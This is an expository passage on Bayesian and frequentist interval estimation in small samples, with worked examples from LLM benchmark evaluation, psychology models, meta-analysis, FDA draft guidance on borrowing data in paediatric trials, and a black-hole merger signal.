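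Real accuracies are unevenly spread, since developers drop tests that every model fails or passes, and a company comparing recent models may find them all between 75% and 90%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true accuracies drawn from three other distributions, but kept the uniform prior in the analysis. One of the distributions was Beta(100, 20), which puts nearly all accuracies between roughly 75% and 90%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, though the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation.

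An interval that is too wide wastes information. An analyst who knew that accuracies followed Beta(100, 20) would report an interval of about 0.77 to 0.90 after nine right answers in ten, a third as wide as the interval from the uniform prior. Few analysts know this much, and one who wrongly assumed this distribution would do much worse than one who used the uniform prior.

Bowyer and colleagues also fixed the true accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, which removes the prior from the simulation altogether, and found much the same pattern. With ten questions there are only eleven possible scores, so it is easy to calculate the coverage exactly:

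| Method, 10 questions | True accuracy 0.5 | True accuracy 0.8 | True accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 89% | 89% | 40% |
| Wilson | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 98% | 97% | 91% |

The Wilson and Bayesian rows are identical because, at each of these accuracies, the two intervals contain the true value for the same scores. For one model and independent questions, the choice between them makes almost no difference to coverage. Coverage falls below 95% for both when the true accuracy is 0.95, so Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for an analyst who needs guaranteed coverage for very good models.

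### A frequentist recommendation

A larger comparison supports frequentist methods for most small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses an interval based on the type of data. To set its defaults for right-or-wrong questions, Arawjo simulated tests of 10 to 100 questions at 12 true accuracies from 0.02 to 0.98, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of accuracy and test size.

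| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.18 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.21 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.23 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 0.21 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.20 |

The uniform prior's lowest coverage figure comes mostly from intervals that narrowly miss the true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.98 and the test has ten questions. The Bayesian interval contains 0.98 after a perfect score, but after nine right answers it ends at 0.977. A model with this accuracy gets a perfect score 82% of the time, so the coverage is 82%. The Wilson interval after nine right answers ends at 0.982, which raises its coverage to 98%. Few people would act differently because an interval ended at 0.982 instead of 0.977. Coverage counts a near miss and a complete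 failure equally, which is a reason to look at how far an interval misses as well as how often.

The Jeffreys prior did slightly better than Wilson on a score that combines the width of the intervals with how far they miss the true value. Arawjo still recommends Wilson, citing a preference for frequentist methods throughout the package. To compare two models' average ratings on a five-point scale, however, the package uses a Bayesian interval with a weak prior, because this gave narrower intervals at about 95% coverage.

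Arawjo also tested the methods on real models' answers, taking small random samples from large existing tests and treating the result on the full test as the truth. The Wilson interval contained the full-test result 95.8% of the time, the uniform-prior interval 95.9%, and the normal approximation 90.6%. But random sampling ensured that each small test resembled the large one, which a company that writes its own 30 questions cannot assume.

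The firmest result in both studies is that the normal approximation fails. It failed even in simulations where the questions were independent, as it assumes, so there is no reason to expect it to do better in practice. The good results for other methods are less certain to hold in practice, because they depend on the same assumption.

### Grouped questions and paired comparisons

Many tests ask several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so the answers are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this with a hierarchical model. The model has an overall accuracy θ, and each passage has its own accuracy drawn from a beta distribution,

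Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

whose mean is θ. The number d controls how similar the passages are. Two answers about the same passage have a correlation of 1/(1 + d). If d is 1 and a test has 20 passages with five questions each, the correlation is 0.5, and the variance of the overall score is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for independent questions. The 100 answers are then worth about 33 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the passages is too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

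The analyst knows neither θ nor d, so Bowyer and colleagues estimated their posterior by drawing 10,000 pairs of values from the prior and weighting each pair by the probability it gave to the observed scores. Even their slowest calculation took about a fifth of a second. Only the interval from this posterior had the right coverage at all test sizes. A standard frequentist correction, which adds the observed covariance between answers about the same passage to the variance, still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. It also gives a perfect score an interval of zero width, because answers that never vary have no covariance.

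This is better evidence for Bayesian methods than the simple case, since Wilson and Clopper–Pearson have no ready-made version for grouped questions. However, the Bayesian analyst again had the right model. Even when the researchers fixed θ, they drew d from the distribution the analyst assumed. They did not report what happens if passages differ much more, or much less, than would be likely under the prior for d. With only a few passages, the data provide little information about d, so the prior would have a large influence.

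The choice of opponents matters too. When two models answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that their Bayesian interval for the difference in accuracy did much better than every non-Bayesian method they tried. They had tried the normal approximation and the bootstrap. Arawjo added a frequentist interval that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012:

| Interval for the difference between two models | Bonett–Price | Bayesian |
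|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Lowest coverage | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False alarms when the models are equally good | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences detected | 20.4% | 24.4% |

Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because it has a better worst case and produces fewer false alarms. But both methods kept false alarms well below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian method detected more real differences, so a researcher who fears missing an improvement could reasonably choose it. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 questions, though analysts need it less at that size.

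### When default priors do harm

In the tests so far, each analysis had one or two main unknowns, and a uniform prior on a rate between 0 and 1 was a mild assumption. Psychologists often fit far larger models to small samples. A *structural equation model* relates traits that can't be observed directly, such as depression or ability, to people's answers on questionnaires. *Dangers of the Defaults* (2020) describes a model with three such traits, 15 questions, and 48 unknown parameters. A sample of 100 people has only about two participants per parameter.

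Researchers often turn to Bayesian software when frequentist methods fail on small samples, and accept its default priors. McNeish (2016), in *On Using Bayesian Methods to Address Small Sample Problems*, warned that this can make matters worse. In his simulations, default priors could produce more biased estimates than frequentist methods, especially those with small-sample corrections. Smid, McNeish and colleagues (2020) reviewed many simulation studies in *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts*. They also found that with small samples and diffuse default priors (very wide ones, meant to have little influence), the bias was often severe and often larger than with frequentist methods. *Bayesian SEM with Informative Priors* (Smid, Depaoli and colleagues, 2018), an earlier summary of the review, reports that the problem was worst for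 variances.

The comparison may be slightly too favourable to the frequentist method. In one of McNeish's simulations with 20 groups, the frequentist software failed to find a usable estimate of a variance in 25% of the datasets and set it to zero. With 50 groups, this happened in 11%. McNeish left these datasets out of the frequentist results, which a researcher with only one dataset could not do, and acknowledged that the method would probably have done worst on them.

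Variances suffer most because the number of groups limits what the data can reveal about them. Suppose a study measures the average score of J schools so precisely that measurement error is negligible, and wants to know the variance V of the true averages between schools. If S is the sum of squared differences between the schools' averages and their overall mean, the likelihood for V is proportional to

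V^(−(J − 1)/2) × exp(−S/(2V)).

The usual frequentist estimate is S/(J − 1), which is right on average. A variance four times this estimate still has 11% of the maximum likelihood with eight schools, but less than a millionth with 50. Testing more pupils in each of the eight schools would not help, because there would still be only eight averages.

Mplus, a program that many psychologists use, gives a single variance a flat prior by default. This looks neutral, but it makes a variance between 100 and 200 a hundred times as probable as one between 0 and 1. With 50 schools the data overrule this assumption. With eight they cannot. Multiplying the likelihood by a flat prior leads to these average estimates when the true variance is 1:

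| Schools | Frequentist estimate | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.09 |

Mplus reports the median, which is 61% too high with eight schools. With five schools, the posterior mean is infinite.

With eight schools, the 95% credible interval for V contains the true value 92% of the time. In a typical dataset it runs from 0.5 to 8.4, compared with 0.4 to 4.1 for the exact frequentist interval. A reader who saw only the posterior median would be badly misled, but the interval would correctly show them that eight schools provide little information about V. Studies that compare methods only by bias do not take the interval into account.

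Defaults for other parameters can be just as odd. In Mplus, the default prior for an average or a regression coefficient has a standard deviation of 100,000, even if the average is a mathematics score between 0 and 100. Another program, blavaan, uses much narrower priors, so the choice of software can change the result. *Dangers of the Defaults* recommends basing the prior on what is known about the scale. For example, if questionnaire scores run from 0 to 20, a normal prior for the average with mean 10 and variance 15 puts only 1% of its probability on impossible values.

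Simulations can easily exaggerate the benefit of such "thoughtful" priors. The teaching example in *Dangers of the Defaults* centres them on the true values, which were known because the data were simulated. A psychologist with a real dataset can rely only on earlier studies and experts, and these may be wrong. The example shows what a good prior can do, but not how often researchers will find one.

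### Bias and total error

Zitzmann, Lüdtke and colleagues (2021), in *On the performance of Bayesian approaches in small samples*, responded to the review by arguing that methods for small samples should be judged by their expected squared error rather than their bias. By that standard, a little bias can be worth accepting to reduce the variance, as in Shmueli's argument about forecasts.

Their argument concerns a slope between groups, such as how much a school's average achievement rises with the average motivation of its pupils. The ordinary estimate divides a covariance by a variance:

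slope = covariance of motivation and achievement between schools / variance of motivation between schools.

With few schools, the estimated variance sometimes comes out close to zero by chance, and the slope then becomes enormous. Zitzmann, Helm and Hecht (2021), in *Prior Specification for More Stable Bayesian Estimation of Multilevel Latent Variable Models*, show how a prior prevents this. The Bayesian estimate of the variance is approximately a weighted average,

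(ν × prior guess + J × estimate from the data) / (ν + J),

where J is the number of schools and ν is the prior effective sample size, counted in schools.

Suppose there are 20 schools, the true variance is 0.1 and the true covariance is 0.07, so the true slope is 0.7. The analyst uses a prior guess of 1 for the variance, ten times too large, but gives it the weight of only one school. If the data happen to give a variance of 0.02 and the right covariance, the ordinary estimate of the slope is 3.5. The prior raises the variance to 0.067, which reduces the estimate to 1.05. If the data give exactly the right variance and covariance, the prior makes the estimate worse, because it raises the variance from 0.1 to 0.14 and reduces the slope from 0.7 to 0.49. The analyst accepts moderate errors like this one in many samples to avoid huge errors in a few.

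Zitzmann and colleagues compared the methods for 20 to 60 groups of five people, with the same true slope and variance. Maximum likelihood had the largest error. The error was smallest with the deliberately wrong guess of 1 for the variance, given the weight of one group. When they gave this guess the weight of five groups, the error rose slightly because the bias began to dominate. In some other settings, a wrong guess with that much weight did worse than maximum likelihood. Most of these results come from approximate formulas, but the Bayesian estimates also did better in a simulation with priors on both the slope and the variance.

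The reply and the review are compatible. Smid and colleagues warned against priors that nobody had thought about, while Zitzmann and colleagues chose theirs to keep the estimates stable. The reply is a good answer for someone who wants one accurate estimate, but it gives much weaker support for treating the posterior as a description of uncertainty. An analyst who deliberately enters a guess ten times too large does not believe that prior, so there is no obvious reason to believe the probabilities that follow from it. The comparison also measured the error of the estimates but not the coverage of the intervals. As Zitzmann and colleagues point out, frequentist methods that penalize extreme estimates have much the same effect without a posterior.

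### Combining two trials, or having only one

A *meta-analysis* combines several trials of the same treatment. Since trials differ in their patients and procedures, analysts often use a hierarchical model, in which the trials' true effects have mean μ and variance τ². The trials correspond to the schools. Many medical questions have only two or three trials.

Suppose two trials estimate a benefit of 0.3 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.1. The best estimate of μ is 0.4, but the 95% interval depends heavily on how the analyst deals with τ²:

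| Treatment of the variance between trials | 95% interval for μ |
|---|---|
| Assume it is zero | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| Estimate it from the two results (t interval) | −0.87 to 1.67 |
| Jeffreys' rule for τ² alone, with a flat prior for μ | −1.11 to 1.91 |
| Jeffreys' rule for μ and τ² together | 0.01 to 0.79 |

The last two rows show intervals from two ways of applying the Jeffreys rule for default priors, and one interval is nearly four times as wide as the other. With two trials, an instruction to use the Jeffreys prior therefore needs to specify how the rule is applied.

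The narrower interval has nearly 100% coverage if all trials have the same true effect. If the true effects differ by far more than the standard errors, its coverage falls to about 80%, while the wider Jeffreys interval still has 95% coverage. A simulation study could therefore favour either interval, depending on which values of τ² the researcher chose. To choose between them, an analyst needs to know how much the effects of real treatments vary from trial to trial, and two trials provide little information about that.

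Other meta-analyses can provide information about τ. The Cochrane database, a large collection of systematic reviews of medical treatments, contains trials on thousands of questions. An analyst can use such a collection to estimate how much effects usually vary between trials, and use the result as the prior for τ. With this prior, the analyst can compute an interval for the average effect μ even from a single trial, which contains no information about τ. If one trial finds a benefit of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, the interval is 0.20 to 0.60 when τ is zero, 0.12 to 0.68 when τ is 0.1, and −0.22 to 1.02 when τ is 0.3. The analysis averages over the possible values of τ, weighted by the prior.

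With a prior of this kind, drawing the true values from the analyst's own prior is no longer an artificial advantage, because the simulated treatments resemble a real collection. The 95% average coverage is then a claim about real treatments. It applies to a new treatment only if that treatment's effects vary from one hospital to the next about as much as those of the treatments in the database. If they vary much more, the interval will be too narrow, and no simulation based on the old trials can reveal this.

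## Clinical trials with few patients

When a disease is rare or the patients are children, a drug company may be unable to recruit enough people for an ordinary trial, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must still decide whether the company may sell the drug. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is draft guidance for companies that want a Bayesian analysis to be their main evidence that a drug works. When the FDA announced the draft in January, it wrote that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children.

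The draft does not bind the FDA or companies. It was still a draft in October 2026, when *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"* (Friede and Röver, 2026) cited it, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

### The success criterion

Before the trial starts, the company must state what result would count as success. In a Bayesian trial the criterion usually has the form

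Pr(d > a) > c.

Here d is the size of the treatment effect, such as the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients. The value a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the threshold that the posterior probability of a benefit must exceed for the trial to succeed. If a is zero and c is 0.975, the trial succeeds when the posterior probability of any benefit is above 97.5%.

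The FDA describes two main ways of choosing c. One is to calibrate it to the *type I error rate*, the share of trials that would succeed if the drug did not work. The usual limit is 2.5%. With a flat prior, normally distributed outcomes and a single analysis at the end, a c of 0.975 gives exactly this rate. If the company also analyses the results halfway through and may stop early for success, the rate rises to about 4%, and c must be about 0.985 to bring it back to 2.5%. For more complicated designs, statisticians find c by simulating thousands of trials of an ineffective drug. The FDA considers calibration suitable when the prior contains no outside information, or when the company uses Bayesian methods only to run a complex design.

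The other way is to read the posterior directly. If the probability that the drug works is 0.98, the FDA and the company decide whether a 0.02 probability that it does not work is small enough for the disease in question. This requires a prior that accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial. The FDA considers this approach suitable for analyses that draw on data from outside the trial.

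Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to combining Bayesian decisions with limits on the type I error rate. Harrell argues that decision-makers need the probability that the drug works, which a type I error rate does not provide.

A trial of cooling after cardiac arrest shows how the choice of c can matter. The Pediatric Inclusion Alliance, which wants trials to include children earlier, described it in a comment on the FDA's draft. Among 295 children whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, 38% of those whom doctors cooled were alive a year later, compared with 29% of those kept at normal temperature, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later Bayesian analysis with an uninformative prior gave a 94% probability of benefit. With a flat prior, this corresponds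 to a one-sided p-value of about 6%, so the evidence is no stronger than before, and it would still fail a criterion of 0.975. But parents and doctors with no better treatment available can use this probability, and they might reasonably accept a lower c than a regulator would.

The FDA also mentions choosing c by weighing the harm of each mistake. Suppose approving a useless drug does harm H₁ and rejecting a useful one does harm H₂. If p is the probability that the drug works, approval has the smaller expected harm when

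p > H₁ / (H₁ + H₂).

A threshold of 0.975 therefore suits someone who thinks that approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as rejecting a useful one. For a fatal childhood disease with no other treatment, few people would choose that ratio.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Frequentists define the false-positive rate as the share of useless drugs that succeed in trials, while Bayesians define it as the share of successful drugs that are useless. The two rates can be very different because the first is conditional on the drug not working and the second is conditional on the trial's success.

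Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in trials that have a type I error rate of 2.5% and detect 80% of the drugs that work. If half of the drugs work, 400 of them succeed, along with about 12 of the useless ones, so 3% of the successes are false. If only 100 of the drugs work, 80 of them succeed, along with about 22 useless ones, so 22% of the successes are false even though the type I error rate is the same.

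A doctor who prescribes an approved drug wants to know the chance that it is useless. This is a Bayesian quantity, and calculating it requires an assumption about how often such drugs work. The FDA therefore distinguishes the *analysis prior*, which the company uses to analyse the real data, from the *design prior*, which it uses to generate true effects in simulations. If the two are the same, the posterior probabilities are automatically calibrated, as in the simulations that drew true accuracies from the analyst's own prior. The FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones, to see how often the trial would give misleading results if the analysis prior were wrong.

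### Borrowing adult data for a trial in children

Most of the FDA's examples involve *borrowing*, which means basing an informative prior on data from earlier patients. Suppose 120 of 200 adults with a rare cancer responded to a drug, and a company now tests it in 24 children. The adults would dominate the result if they counted in full, so the company might give each adult a tenth of the weight of a child. The 120 responses and 80 failures then count as 12 and 8, and the prior for the children's response rate is Beta(12, 8). Statisticians call this a *power prior* because it raises the likelihood of the adult data to a power, here 0.1.

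The prior effective sample size is 12 + 8 = 20 patients, so nearly half of the information in the final analysis will come from adults. For more complicated models, effective sample size has several competing definitions, and the FDA recommends reporting it over the range of plausible results. The effective sample size can exceed the number of patients in the original study if outcomes vary more in the new population than in the old one.

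If 18 of the 24 children respond, the posterior is Beta(30, 14), with a mean of 0.68. A flat prior would give Beta(19, 7), with a mean of 0.73. The adult data pull the estimate down towards 0.6 and make the interval narrower. The probability that more than half of children respond is 99.3% with either prior, because the lower estimate and the narrower interval offset each other.

Now suppose only six of the 24 children respond. Under the prior, the probability of a result this low was 1.3%. This is a *prior-data conflict*, meaning that the data are surprising under the prior.

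| Prior | Mean and 95% interval, 18 of 24 respond | Mean and 95% interval, 6 of 24 respond |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.73 (0.55 to 0.88) | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.45) |
| Adult data, Beta(12, 8) | 0.68 (0.54 to 0.81) | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) |
| Half adult data, half flat | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.85) | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.50) |

With the adult prior, the estimate after six responses is 0.41, between the children's observed rate of 0.25 and the adults' 0.60. The interval excludes the children's observed rate. If a response rate above 30% would make the drug worth using, the adult data raise the probability that it meets this threshold from 34% with the flat prior to 93%.

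The last row of the table shows a *mixture prior*, one way of borrowing less when the data conflict with the prior. The analyst gives a 50% probability to the adult prior being relevant and 50% to the flat prior. Bayes' theorem then updates these probabilities according to how well each prior predicted the result. Under the adult prior, the probability of exactly 18 responses was 7.4%, compared with 4% under the flat prior, so 18 responses would raise the adult prior's weight to 65%. The probability of exactly six responses was 0.7% under the adult prior, so six responses would lower its weight to 16%, and the probability that the response rate is above 30% would be 43%.

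This protection depends on the starting weight. If the analyst had given the adult prior a weight of 90%, six responses would have reduced it only to 63%, and the estimate would have been 0.36. The FDA notes that methods like this usually have less bias and error than a fixed discount when the prior and the new data conflict, but require the analyst to justify more settings. Those settings can't be determined from the data on only 24 children, which is the same problem that default priors had in small samples.

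Even a tenfold discount may be too small. Under the Beta(12, 8) prior, the probability that more than 30% of children respond is 99.7% before any child has taken the drug. The trial would therefore meet a success criterion of 97.5% before it began, and the children's results could change the outcome only to failure. The FDA warns of the same problem when adult data are used without a discount, and recommends a prior with the same average benefit as in adults but much more uncertainty.

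### Diabetes drugs for children

The FDA's examples of borrowing from adult data include two drugs for type 2 diabetes, empagliflozin and linagliptin. The manufacturer's applications for approval for use in children included Bayesian analyses that used the results of adult trials. The manufacturer built a model of the drugs' effects from the earlier studies and used the children's own measurements at the start of the trial to predict their response, rather than assuming that they would respond like the average adult.

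The FDA's reviewers noted that the disease progresses differently in children but concluded that its underlying biology is similar, so the adult data were relevant. No calculation from the trial could have replaced this medical judgement. The FDA describes the analyses as supportive, so they are weaker evidence that it trusts borrowing than a case where the main result depended on borrowed data.

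### REBYOTA

The main analysis for REBYOTA did depend on borrowing. REBYOTA is an enema of microbes from donated human stool, used to prevent repeated infections with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The company Rebiotix originally planned two phase 3 trials (the large trials that normally precede approval) with about 300 patients each. According to an FDA briefing document (2022), the company struggled to recruit patients after the FDA decided in 2013 to tolerate unapproved stool transplants. Patients who could get a transplant elsewhere presumably had less reason to risk getting a placebo in a trial.

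Rebiotix ran one phase 3 trial and combined its results with those of an earlier, smaller phase 2 trial. In phase 3, 180 patients received REBYOTA and 87 received a placebo. Treatment counted as a success if the patient had no infectious diarrhoea for eight weeks. The analysis used a hierarchical model, which gave the phase 2 data more weight the more closely the two trials' results agreed.

*Controversies in the Prevention and Treatment of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Adults* reports that in the phase 3 trial alone, treatment succeeded in 71% of the REBYOTA group and 62% of the placebo group. With a flat prior, those rates imply a probability of about 93% that REBYOTA is better than placebo, and a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −3 to 21 percentage points. After borrowing data from outside the trial, the estimated difference was 13 points, with an interval of 2 to 24,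 and the probability that REBYOTA was better rose to 99.1%.

The FDA had agreed to two success thresholds. REBYOTA passed the lower one, 0.9750338, which represented the evidence of one good trial, but missed the higher one, 0.9993275, which represented the evidence of two independent trials. One minus the higher threshold is about 0.0007, close to 0.025 × 0.025, the chance that two independent trials of a useless drug would both succeed. The FDA approved REBYOTA in 2022.

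Borrowing changed the result mainly by lowering the estimate for the placebo group. *A Comparison of Currently Available and Investigational Fecal Microbiota Transplant Products* reports estimates of 70.4% for REBYOTA and 58.1% for placebo from an earlier version of the combined analysis, so the placebo estimate fell by about four percentage points and the REBYOTA estimate by less than one. The placebo patients in phase 2 must have done worse than those in phase 3. One possible reason is that most patients needed at least two recurrences to enter the phase 2 trial but only one to enter phase 3, and each recurrence makes another more likely. The lower placebo rate may therefore not apply fully to the phase 3 patients. But phase 2 was also randomized, so comparing its own groups was still fair.

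That earlier version gave a probability of 0.986, which rose to 0.991 when the analysts used the phase 3 rules to decide which phase 2 patients to count. In its 2026 draft, the FDA warns that reanalysing completed studies can introduce bias by taking advantage of chance results. Both probabilities lie between the two thresholds, so the change did not affect the conclusion. Berry Consultants, which designs such trials, reports in *Enhancing Phase 3 Trials Through Bayesian Borrowing* that the FDA had agreed to the plan for combining the trials before anyone saw which phase 3 patients had received REBYOTA.

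REBYOTA's approval shows that the FDA will accept a main analysis that might have failed without borrowed data. It does not show that the posterior probability of 0.991 was accurate, because a probability can only be checked over many cases. The FDA also considered safety data from several other studies, so the approval did not depend on the statistics alone. A list of successful applications would not be enough to check accuracy either, because it leaves out the drugs for which borrowing was misleading and the application failed. Even if one in 20 approvals based on borrowing were a mistake, there would be a 36% chance of finding no mistakes in 20 approvals. A proper test would compare the posterior probabilities from many such trials, successful or not, with the results of later and larger studies.

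### Can borrowing raise the power of a trial?

The main objection to borrowing is a mathematical one. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that in many standard settings borrowing cannot increase a trial's power if the type I error rate has to stay within its usual limit. For a trial that counts responses in children, the proof goes as follows:

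1. The adult data are already known, so the decision at the end of the trial depends only on how many children respond.
2. Any method of borrowing, however elaborate, therefore amounts to a list of the numbers of responses that count as success.
3. For a given type I error rate, standard theory already identifies the most powerful list, which is every number at or above some minimum.
4. No method of borrowing with the same type I error rate can have more power than this.

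In one example, a company gives a drug to 40 children and wants to show that more than 20% respond. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. The criterion for success is a posterior probability of 0.95 that the children's response rate exceeds 20%, and power is calculated for a true response rate of 30%.

| Method | Responses needed | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
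| Each adult counts as half a child | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| The weight of the adults depends on how similar the results are | 11 | 16.1% | 69% |

Borrowing from the adult trial raises the power here only because it lowers the number of responses needed, which also makes an ineffective drug more likely to pass. Raising c to 0.97 for the second method, or 0.99 for the third, brings the type I error rate back to 4.3%. But 13 children must then respond, the same number as without the adult data.

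A simulation that the Pediatric Inclusion Alliance cites in favour of borrowing shows the same trade-off. Using adult data reduced the number of patients needed for a trial in children with type 2 diabetes by 75% to 78%, but the false-positive rate was high. When the researchers held that rate to 10%, which is still well above the usual limit, the reduction fell to between 30% and 33%.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues recommend giving up strict control of the type I error rate, rather than the borrowing itself, when relevant outside data exist. The FDA takes a similar position in its draft and advises against using the increase in type I error to measure how much a trial borrows. One of its reasons is that the calculation assumes the drug has no effect, while the prior assumes it probably has one.

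In the trial with 24 children, c is 0.975 and the drug must beat a response rate of 30%. The company needs 12 responses with a flat prior but only eight with the adult prior. A drug with a true rate of exactly 30% doesn't beat the threshold, yet the adult prior raises its chance of success from 3% to 44%. But if the adult prior is right, rates that low are so rare that fewer than one in 500 successful trials would involve a drug that doesn't beat 30%.

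Now suppose the adult prior is too optimistic because only half of the drugs with such good results in adults work equally well in children, with a response rate of 60%, while the other half reach only 30%. Borrowing would then make 30% of successes false, compared with about 3% without it, but the trial would miss fewer than 1% of the good drugs instead of 11%. The case for borrowing therefore depends on how often adult results carry over to children. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues' theorem does not address that question, but evidence from past pairs of adult and child trials could.

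*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for trials that add earlier patients to the untreated group. If the new untreated patients differ greatly from the earlier ones, the type I error rate can approach 100%. The method calculates the ordinary significance level that would lead to the same decision as the Bayesian analysis, given the results in the untreated group. If that level is above a limit fixed in advance, the analyst uses the limit instead. The trial can then benefit from the earlier data, and its type I error rate has a known maximum even if the prior is badly wrong.

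Friede and Röver reply that these error rates describe an artificial situation. The calculation holds fixed both the true average in untreated patients and the result of the earlier study, and repeats only the new trial. But the model assumes that both studies measure the same average. If that average is fixed, the earlier result should vary across repetitions too, and it should rarely be far from the new one. In one of Calderazzo and colleagues' settings, the two results should differ by more than 0.77 only about 5% of the time. Larger gaps would suggest that the model is wrong, and Friede and Röver would then change the model, for example by letting the two groups have different true averages, instead of adjusting the threshold for success.

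Their advice is sound when the analyst can foresee how the groups might differ. However, a model that allows for differences needs a prior for how large they are, and one earlier study provides little information about their size. A fixed limit on errors is crude, but it protects patients even when the groups differ in ways nobody foresaw.

### Comments on the draft

Many organizations that commented on the FDA's draft wanted clearer rules about calibration. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, asked the FDA to specify when it expects calibration to the type I error rate and when calibration is optional. The group also wanted separate advice for trials that borrow information about the treatment effect and trials that borrow information only about a background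 quantity, such as the recovery rate without treatment. The drug company EMD Serono asked how to handle interim analyses in trials without calibration.

Drug companies also want to use these methods more widely. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, another trade group, worried that the draft makes children and rare diseases look like the preferred uses and leaves everything else to case-by-case decisions. It also feared that the documentation requirements would discourage companies from using even uninformative priors, which contain little that needs justifying. These groups have an obvious interest in smaller and cheaper trials, but their request for clearer rules is reasonable because a company has to choose its criterion before it knows the results.

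The American Academy of Pediatrics supported the draft but warned against treating children as a single group. It suggested that adult data may be more relevant to patients aged 13 or over, or weighing more than about 40 kilograms, than to younger or smaller children. The Pediatric Inclusion Alliance made a similar point about infants and toddlers. In a trial like the one with 24 children, this could mean giving the adult data more weight for teenagers than for infants. The company would then need a separate prior for each age group and would have even fewer patients to check each one against.

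## Single events and single samples in astronomy

Astronomers cannot repeat a black hole merger the way a drug company can sometimes repeat a trial. They often have to draw conclusions from one signal, a few hours of observation, or the only universe they can see. They usually report a posterior, which depends on the models they considered as well as on the data.

### A gravitational wave from two black holes

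On 14 January 2025, the two detectors of LIGO, an observatory in the United States, recorded a gravitational wave, a ripple in space that changed distances by about one part in 10²¹. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, trace it to two black holes that spiralled together and merged. It was the clearest signal yet, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 80, compared with 26 for the first detection in 2015. They got from the recording to a posterior as follows:

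1. For any proposed pair of black holes, a waveform model based on general relativity predicts the signal in each detector. The prediction depends on 15 numbers, including the two masses, the spins, the distance and the orientation of the orbit.
2. A noise model gives the probability of whatever remains after subtracting the predicted signal from the data. The researchers estimated how strong the noise was at each frequency.
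3. The prior gives equal probability to all masses (as they appear from Earth), all amounts of spin and all orientations, and spreads the possible locations evenly through space.
4. A computer program draws many combinations of the 15 numbers in proportion to their posterior probability. The middle 90% of the values drawn for one mass is the 90% credible interval for that mass.

If the noise is normally distributed, the likelihood is proportional to

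exp(−½ Σ |dₖ − hₖ(θ)|² / Sₖ).

Here dₖ is the data at frequency k, hₖ(θ) is the predicted signal from black holes with properties θ, and Sₖ is the variance of the noise. A combination of properties gets almost no probability if its predicted signal differs from the data by much more than the noise could explain.

Abac and colleagues repeated the analysis with four waveform models, which approximate the equations of general relativity in different ways. In the table, masses are in multiples of the Sun's mass, and spin is a fraction of the largest possible spin.

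| Quantity | Estimate and 90% interval, main model | Estimates from all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the heavier black hole | 33.6 (32.8 to 34.8) | 33.5 to 33.7 |
| Mass of the lighter black hole | 32.2 (30.9 to 33.0) | 32.1 to 32.3 |
| Mass after the merger | 62.7 (61.6 to 63.7) | 62.5 to 62.9 |
| Distance, billions of light years | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Upper limit on the heavier one's spin | 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.32 |

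The choice of waveform model hardly affects the masses, but it changes the limit on the spin by a third. The prior also affects some quantities more than others. The prior probability is nearly twice as high at the far end of the distance interval as at the near end, because there is more space farther away.

The mass intervals are three to four times narrower than those for the 2015 signal, although each set comes from a single event. One precise measurement can be enough to give a narrow interval, as in Savage's example of weighing a potato.

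A posterior cannot reveal a violation of a law that its model assumes. In 1971, Stephen Hawking proved from general relativity that the total surface area of black holes cannot decrease. The estimates in the table imply that the area grew by about 57%, but this growth does not test Hawking's law because every waveform in that analysis obeys it. Abac and colleagues therefore estimated the initial areas only from data before the merger and the final area only from data after it, and discarded the data in between.

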